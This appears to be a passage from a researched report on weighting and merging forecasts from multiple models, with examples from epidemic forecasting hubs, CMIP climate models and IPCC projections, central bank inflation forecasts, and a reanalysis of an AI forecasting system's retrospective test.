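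The pattern was steadier for individual states, where the two-week weighted median beat the plain median in all three seasons, by 3% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues still prefer the plain median until some weighted method does better more consistently. They note that in the COVID-19 pandemic, weighting worked well for deaths, where the same models stayed accurate, and less well for cases, where the models' accuracy varied from week to week. Even for deaths, *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found that its performance-weighted ensemble was slightly more accurate than an equally weighted one but gave less precise forecasts.

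### Climate models that ran hot

Climate scientists long gave each model equal weight, a practice they call *model democracy*. This produced reasonable ranges as long as the models' climate sensitivities roughly matched other evidence, but in CMIP6 they no longer did. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest post by climate researchers, reports that 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and that 27% were more sensitive than any model in CMIP5. These models tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing its climate. A major review that combined evidence from past climates, recent observations and physics put the likely range of sensitivity at 2.6°C to 4.1°C.

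Researchers have proposed several causes. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) mentions stronger cloud feedbacks, in which warming changes clouds in ways that cause further warming, and the treatment of aerosols, fine particles that affect how much sunlight reaches the ground. In ClimateForesight's *The “hot model” problem*, the climate researcher Enrico Scoccimarro says that more complex models have more parameters whose values are poorly known, which can make the models less accurate.

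For its 2021 report, the IPCC replaced the plain average of the models with what it called *assessed warming*. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they reproduced past warming. It then combined that average with projections from a much simpler climate model, set to the IPCC's own best estimate of climate sensitivity. The result was 0.2°C to 0.7°C less warming in 2100 than the plain average, depending on the emissions scenario.

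But the IPCC published these projections only for global temperature and sea level. Anyone studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the original models, and many researchers kept averaging all of them. ClimateForesight gives the example of a paper in *Science* on the extinction of ocean species. The paper used plain averages and projected warming of about 18°C by 2300 under high emissions.

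In a comment in *Nature*, *Climate simulations* (2022), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues asked other researchers to follow the IPCC's lead. They proposed averaging only models with a *transient climate response* between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. This response is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The screen drops 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's assessed warming. As Elliott and Liao recommend, it discards some models and weights the rest equally, though it uses outside evidence to choose which to discard.

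The comment did not recommend discarding the hot models. There is still a chance of roughly 5% that the true sensitivity is above 5°C, and these models are useful for studying that risk. Its other proposal keeps every model and uses what each one projects at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of the year the model reaches it. A planner who needs to know when that warming will happen must get the date from another source. In a reply, *Climate alone won't define future worlds* (2022), Mike Hulme objected to the claim that the world looks largely the same at 2°C however it gets there. He argued that politics, technology and wealth could make one such world very different from another, which matters more for estimates of harm than for the climate itself.

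### Do weights earned on temperature help with rainfall?

A model that gets past temperatures right may still be wrong about rain. In *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) weighted models by how well they reproduced past global temperature and examined how this affected predictions of three other quantities, including global average rainfall. They concluded that whether the weighting improves predictions depends on the case.

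Weighting models by their temperature record can correct a forecast of another quantity only if the models that warm too much also tend to get that quantity wrong in a consistent direction. This is plausible for anything that rises or falls with global temperature. But Carbon Brief gives drought in the North American Southwest as a case where projections differ greatly for reasons largely unrelated to climate sensitivity. The temperature record gives no reason to prefer one model to another in that case.

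Researchers cannot check a forecast of rainfall in 2080 against observations, so they often use a *perfect model test*. They treat each model in turn as the real climate, weight the others by how well they match its past, and see whether the weighting improves the forecast of its future. The test shows whether the weights would help if reality resembled one of the models, so it cannot detect an error that all the models share.

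Using the screen where it is irrelevant may reduce precision only slightly. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.3, cutting 55 models to 33 would lower the effective number of independent models only from 3.2 to 3.1. The greater danger is that the screen removes the few models that represent an important regional process well.

### Where the next generation stands

The evidence against the hot models has since weakened. Most of it came from comparing the models' past warming with the observed trend. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, found that earlier estimates based on trends up to 2014 were about 0.3°C too low, partly because natural variability had slowed warming. They also estimated a transient climate response of about 2.4°C, using satellite measurements since 2001 of the sunlight the planet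 absorbs and the heat it sends back to space.

Gyuleva and colleagues propose a new range of 1.9°C to 2.6°C. A model with a value of 2.4°C, which the 2022 screen would drop, is well inside this range. A model at 1.6°C, which the screen would keep, is outside it, even though the new range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value and the screen's range only a 66% chance.

The new range is far from secure. It comes from the overlap between the temperature and satellite evidence, and only one family of models matched both trends since 2001. It also assumes the models share no large bias, which the Pacific trends make doubtful. Gyuleva and colleagues point to another weakness of weighting by past performance. Most modellers adjust their models, directly or indirectly, to match the temperature record, so a good match is weaker evidence of which model is right.

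Most climate scientists now accept that some form of weighting is necessary, according to *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026). The paper compares methods that score each model separately with methods that, like stacking, score the weighted ensemble as a whole. (Climate scientists often call the second kind "Bayesian model averaging", although statisticians use that name for a different method.) Scoring the whole ensemble automatically accounts for near-copies among the models, but it can make the result look too certain. For example, with 38 artificial models, if the analyst starts by treating every possible set of weights as equally likely, nearly all the weighted averages fall close to the plain average. Even before any data are used, their standard deviation is only about a sixth of the models' own. A prior that favours more uneven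 weights raises this to about 70%.

The next climate models, those of CMIP7, are arriving now. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expected the first results by the summer of 2026 and wider publication by the end of the year, in time for the next IPCC assessment. As of May, governments had not agreed when the assessment's reports would appear. A new tool quickly scores each model against observations, but researchers still have to decide whether to weight the models by those scores. They will have a longer record to use, because the CMIP7 simulations of the past run to the end of 2021, while those of CMIP6 stopped in 2014.

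## Merging the models' probability distributions

After choosing the weights, the analyst still has to merge the models' probability distributions into one. No merging rule is universally accepted, and different rules can give very different results, as Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues note in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022).

### Three rules for one hospital

Let *F*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability that model *i* gives to an outcome of at most *x*, and let *w*ᵢ be its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The *linear pool* averages the models' probabilities:

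*F*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*x*).

BMA and stacking both produce linear pools and differ only in how they set the weights. *Quantile averaging* instead averages the models' medians, their 95th percentiles and so on. If *F*ᵢ⁻¹(*u*) is the value that the outcome stays below with probability *u*, according to model *i*, then

*F*⁻¹(*u*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ⁻¹(*u*).

The *logarithmic pool*, also called the geometric pool, multiplies the models' probability densities after raising each to the power of its weight:

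*f*(*x*) = *c* × *f*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × *f*₂(*x*)^*w*₂ × …,

where the constant *c* makes the total probability 1.

Suppose a hospital has room for 190 patients, and two equally trusted models forecast how many it will have next week. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, but one is centred on 100 and the other on 200. The first model gives almost no chance of more than 190 patients, and the second gives 84%. The linear pool averages these to 42%.

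Quantile averaging gives a bell curve centred on 150, still with a standard deviation of 10. The hospital's capacity is four standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of overflow is only about 1 in 30,000. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives exactly the same curve, because

exp(−(*x* − 100)²/400) × exp(−(*x* − 200)²/400)

is proportional to exp(−(*x* − 150)²/200). This curve puts a 68% chance on there being 140 to 160 patients. Each model gives that range a chance of about 1 in 30,000.

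All three merged forecasts have the same mean, 150, so a manager who saw only the mean could not tell them apart. The choice of merging rule matters more here than the choice of weights. For quantile averaging to give a 42% chance of overflow, the second model would need 88% of the weight.

Taking the median of the models, as many epidemic hubs do, can remove a correct warning along with the extreme forecasts. If a third model forecast 110 patients with the same standard deviation, the median forecast would be identical to that model's and give almost no chance of overflow, while the linear pool would still give 28%.

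The upper tail can matter in real decisions too. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* compared ways of controlling an outbreak in a county, including staying closed and a two-week intervention. The median forecasts of peak hospital patients were similar, but if the county had 200 beds, the merged distribution gave a 34% chance of running out of beds under the two-week intervention and 11% under staying closed.

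### What the disagreement means

The linear pool's variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance among their means. In the hospital example this is 100 + 2,500, which gives a standard deviation of 51. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance among the means when the models' curves have the same shape.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, explain that the linear pool and quantile averaging differ in what they assume about why models disagree. The linear pool treats disagreement as real uncertainty that the forecast should keep, which suits models that are rival accounts of what may happen. When the models are instead noisy versions of one good forecast, their disagreement is like sampling error and should cancel out, so quantile averaging is the better fit.

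One test compared the linear pool with quantile averaging on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different transmission rates, and in one version two of them assumed that immunity wanes. Models without waning immunity predicted at most 1,000 infections in a year. The others predicted either 500 to 1,000, if the disease died out after the first wave, or 1,500 to 2,000, if it persisted. The linear pool kept both ranges. Quantile averaging moved the higher range to between 1,000 and 1,500 and scored worse than the linear pool on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

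Quantile averaging gave the better forecast of the outbreak's worst week on 54% of outcomes. The worst week comes in the first wave, when waning immunity has little effect, so the models' forecasts of it differed mainly because they assumed different transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging did better on 71% of outcomes. The best rule can therefore differ between two forecasts from the same set of models. The simulated outcomes all came from assumptions within the models' range, so the test does not show how well either rule works when the truth lies outside that range.

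Even when models disagree only because of sampling error, quantile averaging can produce too narrow a distribution if there are few models, because it leaves out the error in the average of their centres. In the hospital example, the two models' centres have a standard deviation of about 71, so their average has a standard error of about 50. Reducing that error to 10 would take about 50 independent models, and the US COVID-19 models were equivalent to fewer than two.

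### Why good forecasts make a pool that is too wide

The linear pool has the opposite problem when the models are good. A forecast is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, the outcome falls below a calibrated forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time and below its 50th percentile half the time. Over many forecasts, the percentiles at which the outcomes fall are therefore spread evenly from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12.

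Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts that differ from each other is always too wide. The outcome's percentile in the pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the models. With two equally weighted models whose percentiles have correlation *r*, the variance of this average is

(1 + *r*)/2 × 1/12,

which is less than 1/12 unless *r* is 1. The outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the pooled forecast too often.

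Suppose next week's admissions differ from the usual number by the sum of three independent amounts, each with mean zero and variance 100. One model measures the first amount, another measures the second, and nobody can foresee the third. Each model is calibrated and gives a variance of 200. The linear pool's variance averages 250, but the squared error of its centre averages only 150. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 200, which is also too wide. A single model with both measurements could add them and reach a variance of 100. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that combining the information behind the forecasts would be best, but forecasters often cannot or will not share it.

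Real models are often too confident, and in those cases the linear pool's extra width helps. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asks teams to project what would happen over the coming months under stated assumptions, such as the arrival of a new variant. It combines their projections in a linear pool, but trims the most extreme probabilities. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked the projections for weeks when the assumptions still resembled reality. The typical model's 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases only 40% of the time, compared with 79% for the trimmed pool. The trimmed pool also did better than an untrimmed one and better than the median of the models' quantiles.

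The evidence from other forecasts is mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, compared the rules on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Quantile averaging was more accurate than the linear pool for the country as a whole but less accurate for groups of states. With the right slope, an intermediate rule that averages the curves along a slanted line, instead of vertically or horizontally, beat both for the groups of states. Analysts need a record of past forecasts and outcomes to choose that slope, or to correct a linear pool's width by passing its probabilities through an adjustable curve, as Gneiting and Ranjan recommend.

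The linear pool also complicates the advice to collect different kinds of models. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), diverse forecasts may improve the central estimate but make the pooled distribution worse. In the hospital example, pooling two models that miss in opposite directions would give an accurate mean but a very wide distribution.

### Properties that conflict

Instead of comparing track records, an analyst can decide which properties a merging rule should have and look for a rule that has them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review this approach. Two of the properties are

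- *eventwise independence*: the merged probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the models give to that event;
- *unanimity preservation*: if all the models have the same distribution, the merged distribution is the same too.

If there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear pools have both properties. Eventwise independence is convenient because adding hail to a list of possible events cannot change the merged probability of snow. But it requires the weights to be the same for every event. An analyst who trusts one model on temperature and another on rainfall cannot weight the models differently for the two variables, because the merged probabilities might not add up to 1.

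A third property is being *externally Bayesian*, which means that merging the models and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each model and then merging them. The linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wet autumn | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a flood after a wet autumn | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of both | 9% | 9% |

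An analyst who merges the models first, with equal weights, gets a 50% chance of a wet autumn and a 9% chance of a wet autumn followed by a flood. If the autumn turns out wet, the chance of a flood becomes 9/50, or 18%. An analyst who waits for the wet autumn, updates each model and then merges them gets the average of 10% and 90%, which is 50%.

The gap arises because the first analyst in effect changed the weights. Model 1 gave the wet autumn nine times the probability Model 2 did, so Bayes' rule raises Model 1's weight from 50% to 90%. The merged probability is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. The second analyst would also get 18% by updating the weights along with the models. If one of the two models is true, 18% is the right answer. Dietrich and List warn that with fixed weights, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release evidence.

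### What the logarithmic pool keeps and loses

The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, meaning that the result is the same whether the analyst merges the models before or after updating on new evidence. The evidence multiplies each model's probability for a given state by the same factor, and because the weights add up to 1, it multiplies the merged probability by that factor too. For the three possibilities in the example (a wet autumn with a flood, a wet autumn without one, and a dry autumn), the equal-weight pool gives 18.75%, 18.75% and 62.5%. After a wet autumn, the chance of a flood is 50% in either order. The drawback of this consistency is that the pool takes no account of how badly Model 2 predicted the autumn.

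The logarithmic pool lacks eventwise independence, so the probability it gives an event can depend on how finely the analyst divides up the possibilities, even when the models' probabilities for that event stay the same. In the example, it gives a wet autumn a 37.5% chance. If the analyst had listed only "wet" and "dry", without dividing the wet autumns by whether a flood follows, it would have given 50%.

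A single model can also rule out a state, or nearly rule it out, in the logarithmic pool. If one model gives a state a probability of zero, the pool does too, whatever probability the other models give it. The pool nearly ruled out overflow at the hospital because the first model gave 200 patients such a tiny probability that the second model's forecast could not make up for it.

The only merging rules that are both externally Bayesian and eventwise independent are those that adopt a single model's distribution and ignore the rest. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports several statisticians' reply that a merged distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. This argument holds if the distribution only summarizes opinion. It is less convincing when an agency acts on the distribution and updates it every week, because the agency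 is then using it as a belief.

Unanimity preservation is not always desirable either. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in the same dose. The doctor should arguably become more confident, but any average of the two figures is below 97%. Dietrich and List therefore recommend multiplying the probabilities, without averaging, when each source has its own private evidence. If two sources start from even odds and each reaches 90% on separate evidence, multiplying gives

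(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 98.8%.

Multiplying is seldom appropriate for scientific models, because they share so much data and code that it would count the same evidence twice. It would also be a mistake in the hospital example, where it gives an even narrower curve around 150. Two independent measurements with a standard deviation of 10 would almost never differ by 100, so at least one of the models must be less accurate than its standard deviation implies.

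Roussos argues that many theoretical reasons for preferring one pooling rule to another do not apply to realistic policy cases, and cautiously recommends the linear pool. He adds that any pooling method relies on value judgements, hidden in the choice of how to score the forecasts.

### Merging beliefs and values together

Advisers often differ about what matters as well as about what will happen. Even when all members of a group want the same thing, doing it can be a mistake.

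Suppose two towns on the same river consider digging a channel. If the next flood comes from the river, the channel will save the upstream town 2 and cost the coastal town 3. If the flood comes from the sea, it will save the coastal town 2 and cost the upstream town 3. The upstream town is 90% sure that the flood will come from the river, and the coastal town is 90% sure that it will come from the sea. Each town expects to gain

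0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5,

so both vote for the channel. Yet whichever flood comes, the two towns together lose 1.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. The towns agree on the action only because their disagreement about the facts offsets their conflict of interest. If they averaged their probabilities and their values separately, they would expect a loss of 0.5 each and reject a plan they both favour.

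*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, 1979) shows that this conflict is general. Suppose a group forms its probabilities from its members' probabilities and its values from its members' values, then maximises expected value. No such method can always respect unanimous preferences between actions, unless one member dictates. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) proves a related result without assuming that the group merges beliefs and values separately. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, a group that maximises expected value and respects every unanimous preference must adopt one member's preferences.

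Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler replied in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that a group must respect a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities that the choice depends on. This weaker requirement still implies that the group's probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities, as in the linear pool, and that its values are a weighted average of their values. The two towns disagree about where the flood will come from, so the group is free to reject the channel.

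Their condition removes the impossibility, but agreement on a probability can also be spurious. In the autumn example, both models give a 9% chance of a wet autumn followed by a flood, but for opposite reasons, and they disagree once the weather is known. An agency should therefore ask its advisers separately what they expect to happen, why, and how much each outcome matters, rather than only what to do.

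### Keeping the distributions separate

An analyst can also leave the distributions unmerged. If one expert gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 40%, the group can report the whole range from 20% to 40%, as Elkin and Pettigrew describe. For the hospital, the chance of overflow would be anywhere from practically zero to 84%. The analyst updates each distribution separately, so the order of merging and learning no longer matters. After a wet autumn, the chance of a flood is between 10% and 90%.

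The IPCC did something similar for sea level in its report *Climate Change 2021*. Most of the uncertainty about high sea levels comes from the ice sheets, especially in Antarctica. Once the floating ice shelves that hold back the glaciers are gone, tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. Scientists disagree about whether this could happen fast enough to matter soon, and most ice-sheet models leave it out.

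The IPCC published one set of sea-level projections that included only processes in which it had at least medium confidence. A second set, labelled low confidence, also drew on a model in which ice cliffs collapse and on a survey of experts. The table gives the central ranges for very high emissions, in metres above the 1995 to 2014 average.

| Year | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
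| 2100 | 0.63 to 1.01 | 0.63 to 1.60 |
| 2150 | 0.98 to 1.88 | 0.98 to 4.82 |

Even the medium-confidence ranges span several methods of projecting ice loss instead of averaging them. Each range runs from the methods' lowest 17th percentile to their highest 83rd percentile, so it has a probability of at least 66% under every method.

A linear pool would have needed a weight for the collapse projections, and nobody had good evidence for one. Suppose the chance of more than 1.5 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 is practically zero without the collapse and 50% with it. A weight of 2% on the collapse makes the merged chance 1%, and a weight of 20% makes it 10%. A planner who saw only the merged figure could not tell that it came almost entirely from a guess about one process.

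Separate distributions are also easier to revise. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) ran three ice models of Thwaites Glacier, one of the places where scientists most feared such a collapse. The simulated cliffs did not go into runaway collapse this century, even when the team removed the ice shelf at once. A planner can use this result to lower the high projections for 2100 and leave the medium-confidence ones alone, but it is much weaker evidence about 2150.

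One badly built model can greatly widen a set of distributions, because every model in the set counts fully, however little evidence supports it. The set may still miss a process that all the models leave out. It also gives no single probability for calculating an expected value, so the decision-maker needs a different kind of decision rule.

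## Testing the combined forecast before relying on it

A combined forecast can look precise even when its probabilities are wrong, so an agency should compare it with real outcomes before acting on it. Epidemic forecasters can do this every week and central banks every few months. Climate scientists who project the year 2100 can't wait for the outcome, so they need another way to test their forecasts.

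### Three ways to score a forecast

To check *calibration*, an analyst collects all the occasions when the forecast gave an event a particular probability, such as 70%, and counts how often the event happened. If it happened on 68 occasions out of 100, the forecast is close to calibrated. If it happened on 45, the forecast was overconfident. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

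*Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast's intervals. Out of twenty 95% intervals, about 19 should contain the outcome. If only 16 do, coverage is 80%. A calibrated forecaster would cover 16 or fewer less than 2% of the time, provided the 20 cases are independent. Cases in an epidemic are seldom independent, because forecasts for many states fail in the same week. If the states' hits and misses have a correlation of 0.5, 50 states in one week count as about two independent cases, by the formula for the effective number of models.

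A forecaster can always get high coverage by making the intervals very wide, so evaluators also need a score that rewards precision. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one that epidemic hubs use. It is built from the *interval score*. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*,

interval score = width + (2/*α*) × distance of the outcome outside the interval,

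and lower scores are better. Suppose a hospital's 80% interval for next week's admissions runs from 80 to 120, so *α* is 0.2. If 110 patients arrive, the score is just the width, 40. If 130 arrive, it is 40 + 10 × 10 = 140.

The penalty of 2/*α* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the interval they actually believe. For an 80% interval, raising the top by one patient always adds 1 to the score, and subtracts 10 whenever the outcome is higher still. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of a higher outcome is above 1 in 10, and the top of an 80% interval should be where that chance is 1 in 10. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest forecasts in this way *proper*.

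The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines *K* intervals with the error of the median, *m*. If the outcome is *y*,

WIS = [½|*y* − *m*| + Σₖ (*α*ₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / (*K* + ½).

For a forecast with a median of 100 and a single 80% interval from 80 to 120, an outcome of 110 gives a WIS of (5 + 4)/1.5 = 6. The table compares this forecast with one that has the same median but a much wider 80% interval.

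| 80% interval | WIS if 110 patients arrive | WIS if 130 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 6.0 | 19.3 |
| 40 to 160 | 11.3 | 18.0 |

The WIS penalises bad misses fairly lightly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the outcome is 190, the first gets the better log score, because its wider distribution makes 190 slightly less improbable. The second gets the better WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better) because it is closer to the outcome. They argue that closeness matters more for planning hospital beds. But a hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile of either forecast would have had at most 128 beds. They suggest that the log score may be the better choice where a single bad miss would be very harmful.

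### Case forecasts that failed when cases were changing

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead, made by 24 teams. This is less evidence than it sounds, because about 97% of the forecasts were for individual counties and all of them covered the same year and a half and the same few waves.

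At the state level, only 7 of 22 models beat the no-change baseline. Most models were overconfident, and no team's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time.

Lopez and colleagues then sorted the weeks in each state into four phases, based on estimates of how many people each infected person was infecting.

| Phase | How the forecasts did |
|---|---|
| Rising | Worst scores for most teams, with too few cases forecast. Coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves |
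| Peak | Better scores, but forecasts of a further increase were most common here, just as growth was ending |
| Falling | Second-worst scores for most teams, with too many cases forecast |
| Trough | Highest coverage for nearly all teams, though many forecasts expected a further decline |

Most teams did worse than the baseline while cases were rising or falling, even though the baseline always forecasts no change. The baseline scored better because its intervals were wider. The hub's ensemble was one of only two models to beat the baseline in all four phases, but it was also overconfident. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of its 95% intervals for the following week contained the outcome. Combining the teams' forecasts did little to correct the overconfidence that most of them shared, as the error correlations in the hub would suggest.

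Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who include the hub's leaders, explain why the hub cut back its case forecasts in September 2021. The ensemble's 95% intervals for cases had contained about 90% of outcomes one week ahead but less than 80% at three and four weeks, with long runs of failure during several waves. On 6 September the hub stopped including case forecasts for three and four weeks ahead in its official ensemble, and by 27 September it offered only one week. It also cut the range of its hospital forecasts from 28 days to 14.

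The hub had set no standard in advance. After looking at the results, its leaders informally agreed that a forecast is reliable enough to publish unless its 95% intervals contain less than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. Because they chose this rule after the fact, it is weak evidence about past forecasts, but it is a sensible rule for withdrawing future ones.

The one-week forecasts failed soon afterwards. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the CDC posted its last set of case forecasts. In most places, the number of cases fell outside their 95% interval at every range from one to four weeks ahead.

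Judging forecasts only by the weeks when something dramatic happened can favor forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Suppose cases surge in one week out of ten and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a surge every week is calibrated, but in the surge weeks alone they look much worse than one who always says 90%. Reich and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They still blame the models for the failures, because these lasted several weeks at a time and recurred in separate waves. An analyst can avoid the problem by grouping weeks by what forecasters knew at the time, such as whether cases had risen for the past two weeks, rather than by what happened next.

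### Why deaths were easier to forecast

The same hub forecast deaths much more reliably. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, which covers 79 weeks to October 2021, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Its weighted interval score (WIS) was 39% lower than the baseline's. Reich and colleagues found that its advantage over the baseline grew from 33% for forecasts one week ahead to 47% for forecasts four weeks ahead, whereas for cases the advantage shrank as forecasts reached further ahead.

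Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they lag behind them. Most people who die of COVID-19 test positive some time before, so a team forecasting deaths can start from the cases already reported. Teams forecasting cases have no equally good early signal. Reich and colleagues tried several sources of digital data, which improved case forecasts modestly while cases were stable but often stopped helping when cases rose quickly. Lopez and colleagues add that hospital forecasts in France, which also used local case counts, did well too.

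Even the death forecasts did badly in some fast-changing waves. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. The delay between infection and death makes deaths easier to predict, but it also makes the forecasts less useful, because the infections have already happened by the time deaths are about to rise. A health agency that needs a forecast early enough to act on may therefore have to use an unreliable one.

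### The inflation that almost everyone missed

Before 2021, inflation forecasters in rich countries had a long record of small errors. Then nearly all of them underestimated inflation by several percentage points at the same time.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, August 2021 | A peak of about 4% | A peak of 11.1% in October 2022 |
| US Federal Reserve policymakers (median), December 2021 | 2.6% in 2022 | Nearly 6% |
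| European Central Bank staff, December 2021 | 3.2% in 2022 | 8.4% |
| European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, October 2021 | 1.9% in 2022 | 8.4% |

Averaging the two euro-area forecasts would not have helped. Their mean is about 2.6%, and any other weighted average would have fallen between 1.9% and 3.2%. Traders in financial markets also underestimated how expensive gas and oil would become in 2022. Many central banks take their energy price assumptions from futures markets, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery, so one wrong input entered many forecasts that looked independent.

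Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which forecasters could not reasonably have included in a model in August 2021, explains only part of the Bank of England's error. UK inflation had already reached 5.4% in December 2021, well above the Bank's forecast peak. A test on the ten years before the pandemic would not have revealed the weakness, because those years contained no comparable supply shock.

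In July 2023 the Bank of England announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting. Bernanke found that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar errors, so it is hard to blame the Bank's own models for most of its errors. According to the Bank of England (2024), the review made 12 recommendations, covering better data, software and models, a process for learning from past errors, and clearer communication of risks. Bernanke also advised the Bank to replace its *fan charts*, which show a spread of probabilities around the central forecast, with alternative scenarios.

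The Bank promised to act on all 12. It has since published scenarios alongside its central forecast, such as one in which high inflation persists because people have come to expect it. Since November 2025, each member of its rate-setting committee has also explained their own view in the published minutes. These changes help the public see what could go wrong, but they don't make a shock like that of 2022 easier to predict, and a scenario helps only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

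### Testing on the past

Waiting for new outcomes is slow, so researchers often test a method on past ones. They make a forecast as if from an earlier date and compare it with what happened. Such tests are hard to run without using information that nobody had at the time.

A recent case involves an AI system from Google. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how it works:

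1. A language model writes a forecasting program.
2. The system runs the program on past data and scores it, in this case by its WIS.
3. A search method chooses which program to improve next. It favours programs with good scores but also returns to ones it has seldom tried, so that it does not get stuck.
4. The language model rewrites the chosen program, and the cycle repeats, up to 2,000 times in each COVID-19 search.

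Researchers can also give the language model ideas to follow. For COVID-19 hospital admissions, they gave it short descriptions of eight models from the US hub, instructions for combining pairs of these models, and new ideas from two other AI tools. Fourteen of the resulting strategies beat the hub's ensemble, and ten of those fourteen were combinations of two models.

These 14 wins come from forecasts made on only three dates, all in April 2025. Over so short a period, a strategy as good as the ensemble would beat it about half the time, so anyone who tries dozens of strategies should expect many winners. The 14 wins are therefore weak evidence that any one of these strategies would keep winning. Among the weighted flu ensembles, for example, the best one in one season lost to the plain median in the next.

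Aygün and colleagues also tested the system over the whole 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, it chose a model based on the previous six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11%. But the system used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the hub's teams had to work with the numbers available each week. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures afterwards.

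In August 2026, Bracher and Funk reanalysed this season-long test in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouping the forecasts by how much the newest data point available at the time was later revised.

| Later revision of the latest data point | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
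| Over 25% | 0.69 |

Where the data were barely revised, the two were equally accurate. The forecasts made on 28 December 2024, in the holiday season when reporting is least reliable, accounted for 28% of the total gain. The 9 combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the gain.

Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains almost all of the improvement. The table's results for the smallest and largest revisions support this, but those in between are less clear. Google's model was 8% better even when revisions were only 1% to 5%. Earlier data points may have changed more than the latest one, or the model may have had a small real advantage. Rerunning the system on the data available each week would settle the question. Bracher and Funk did not retest the 14 strategies, but a comparison that uses later data could have the same problem.

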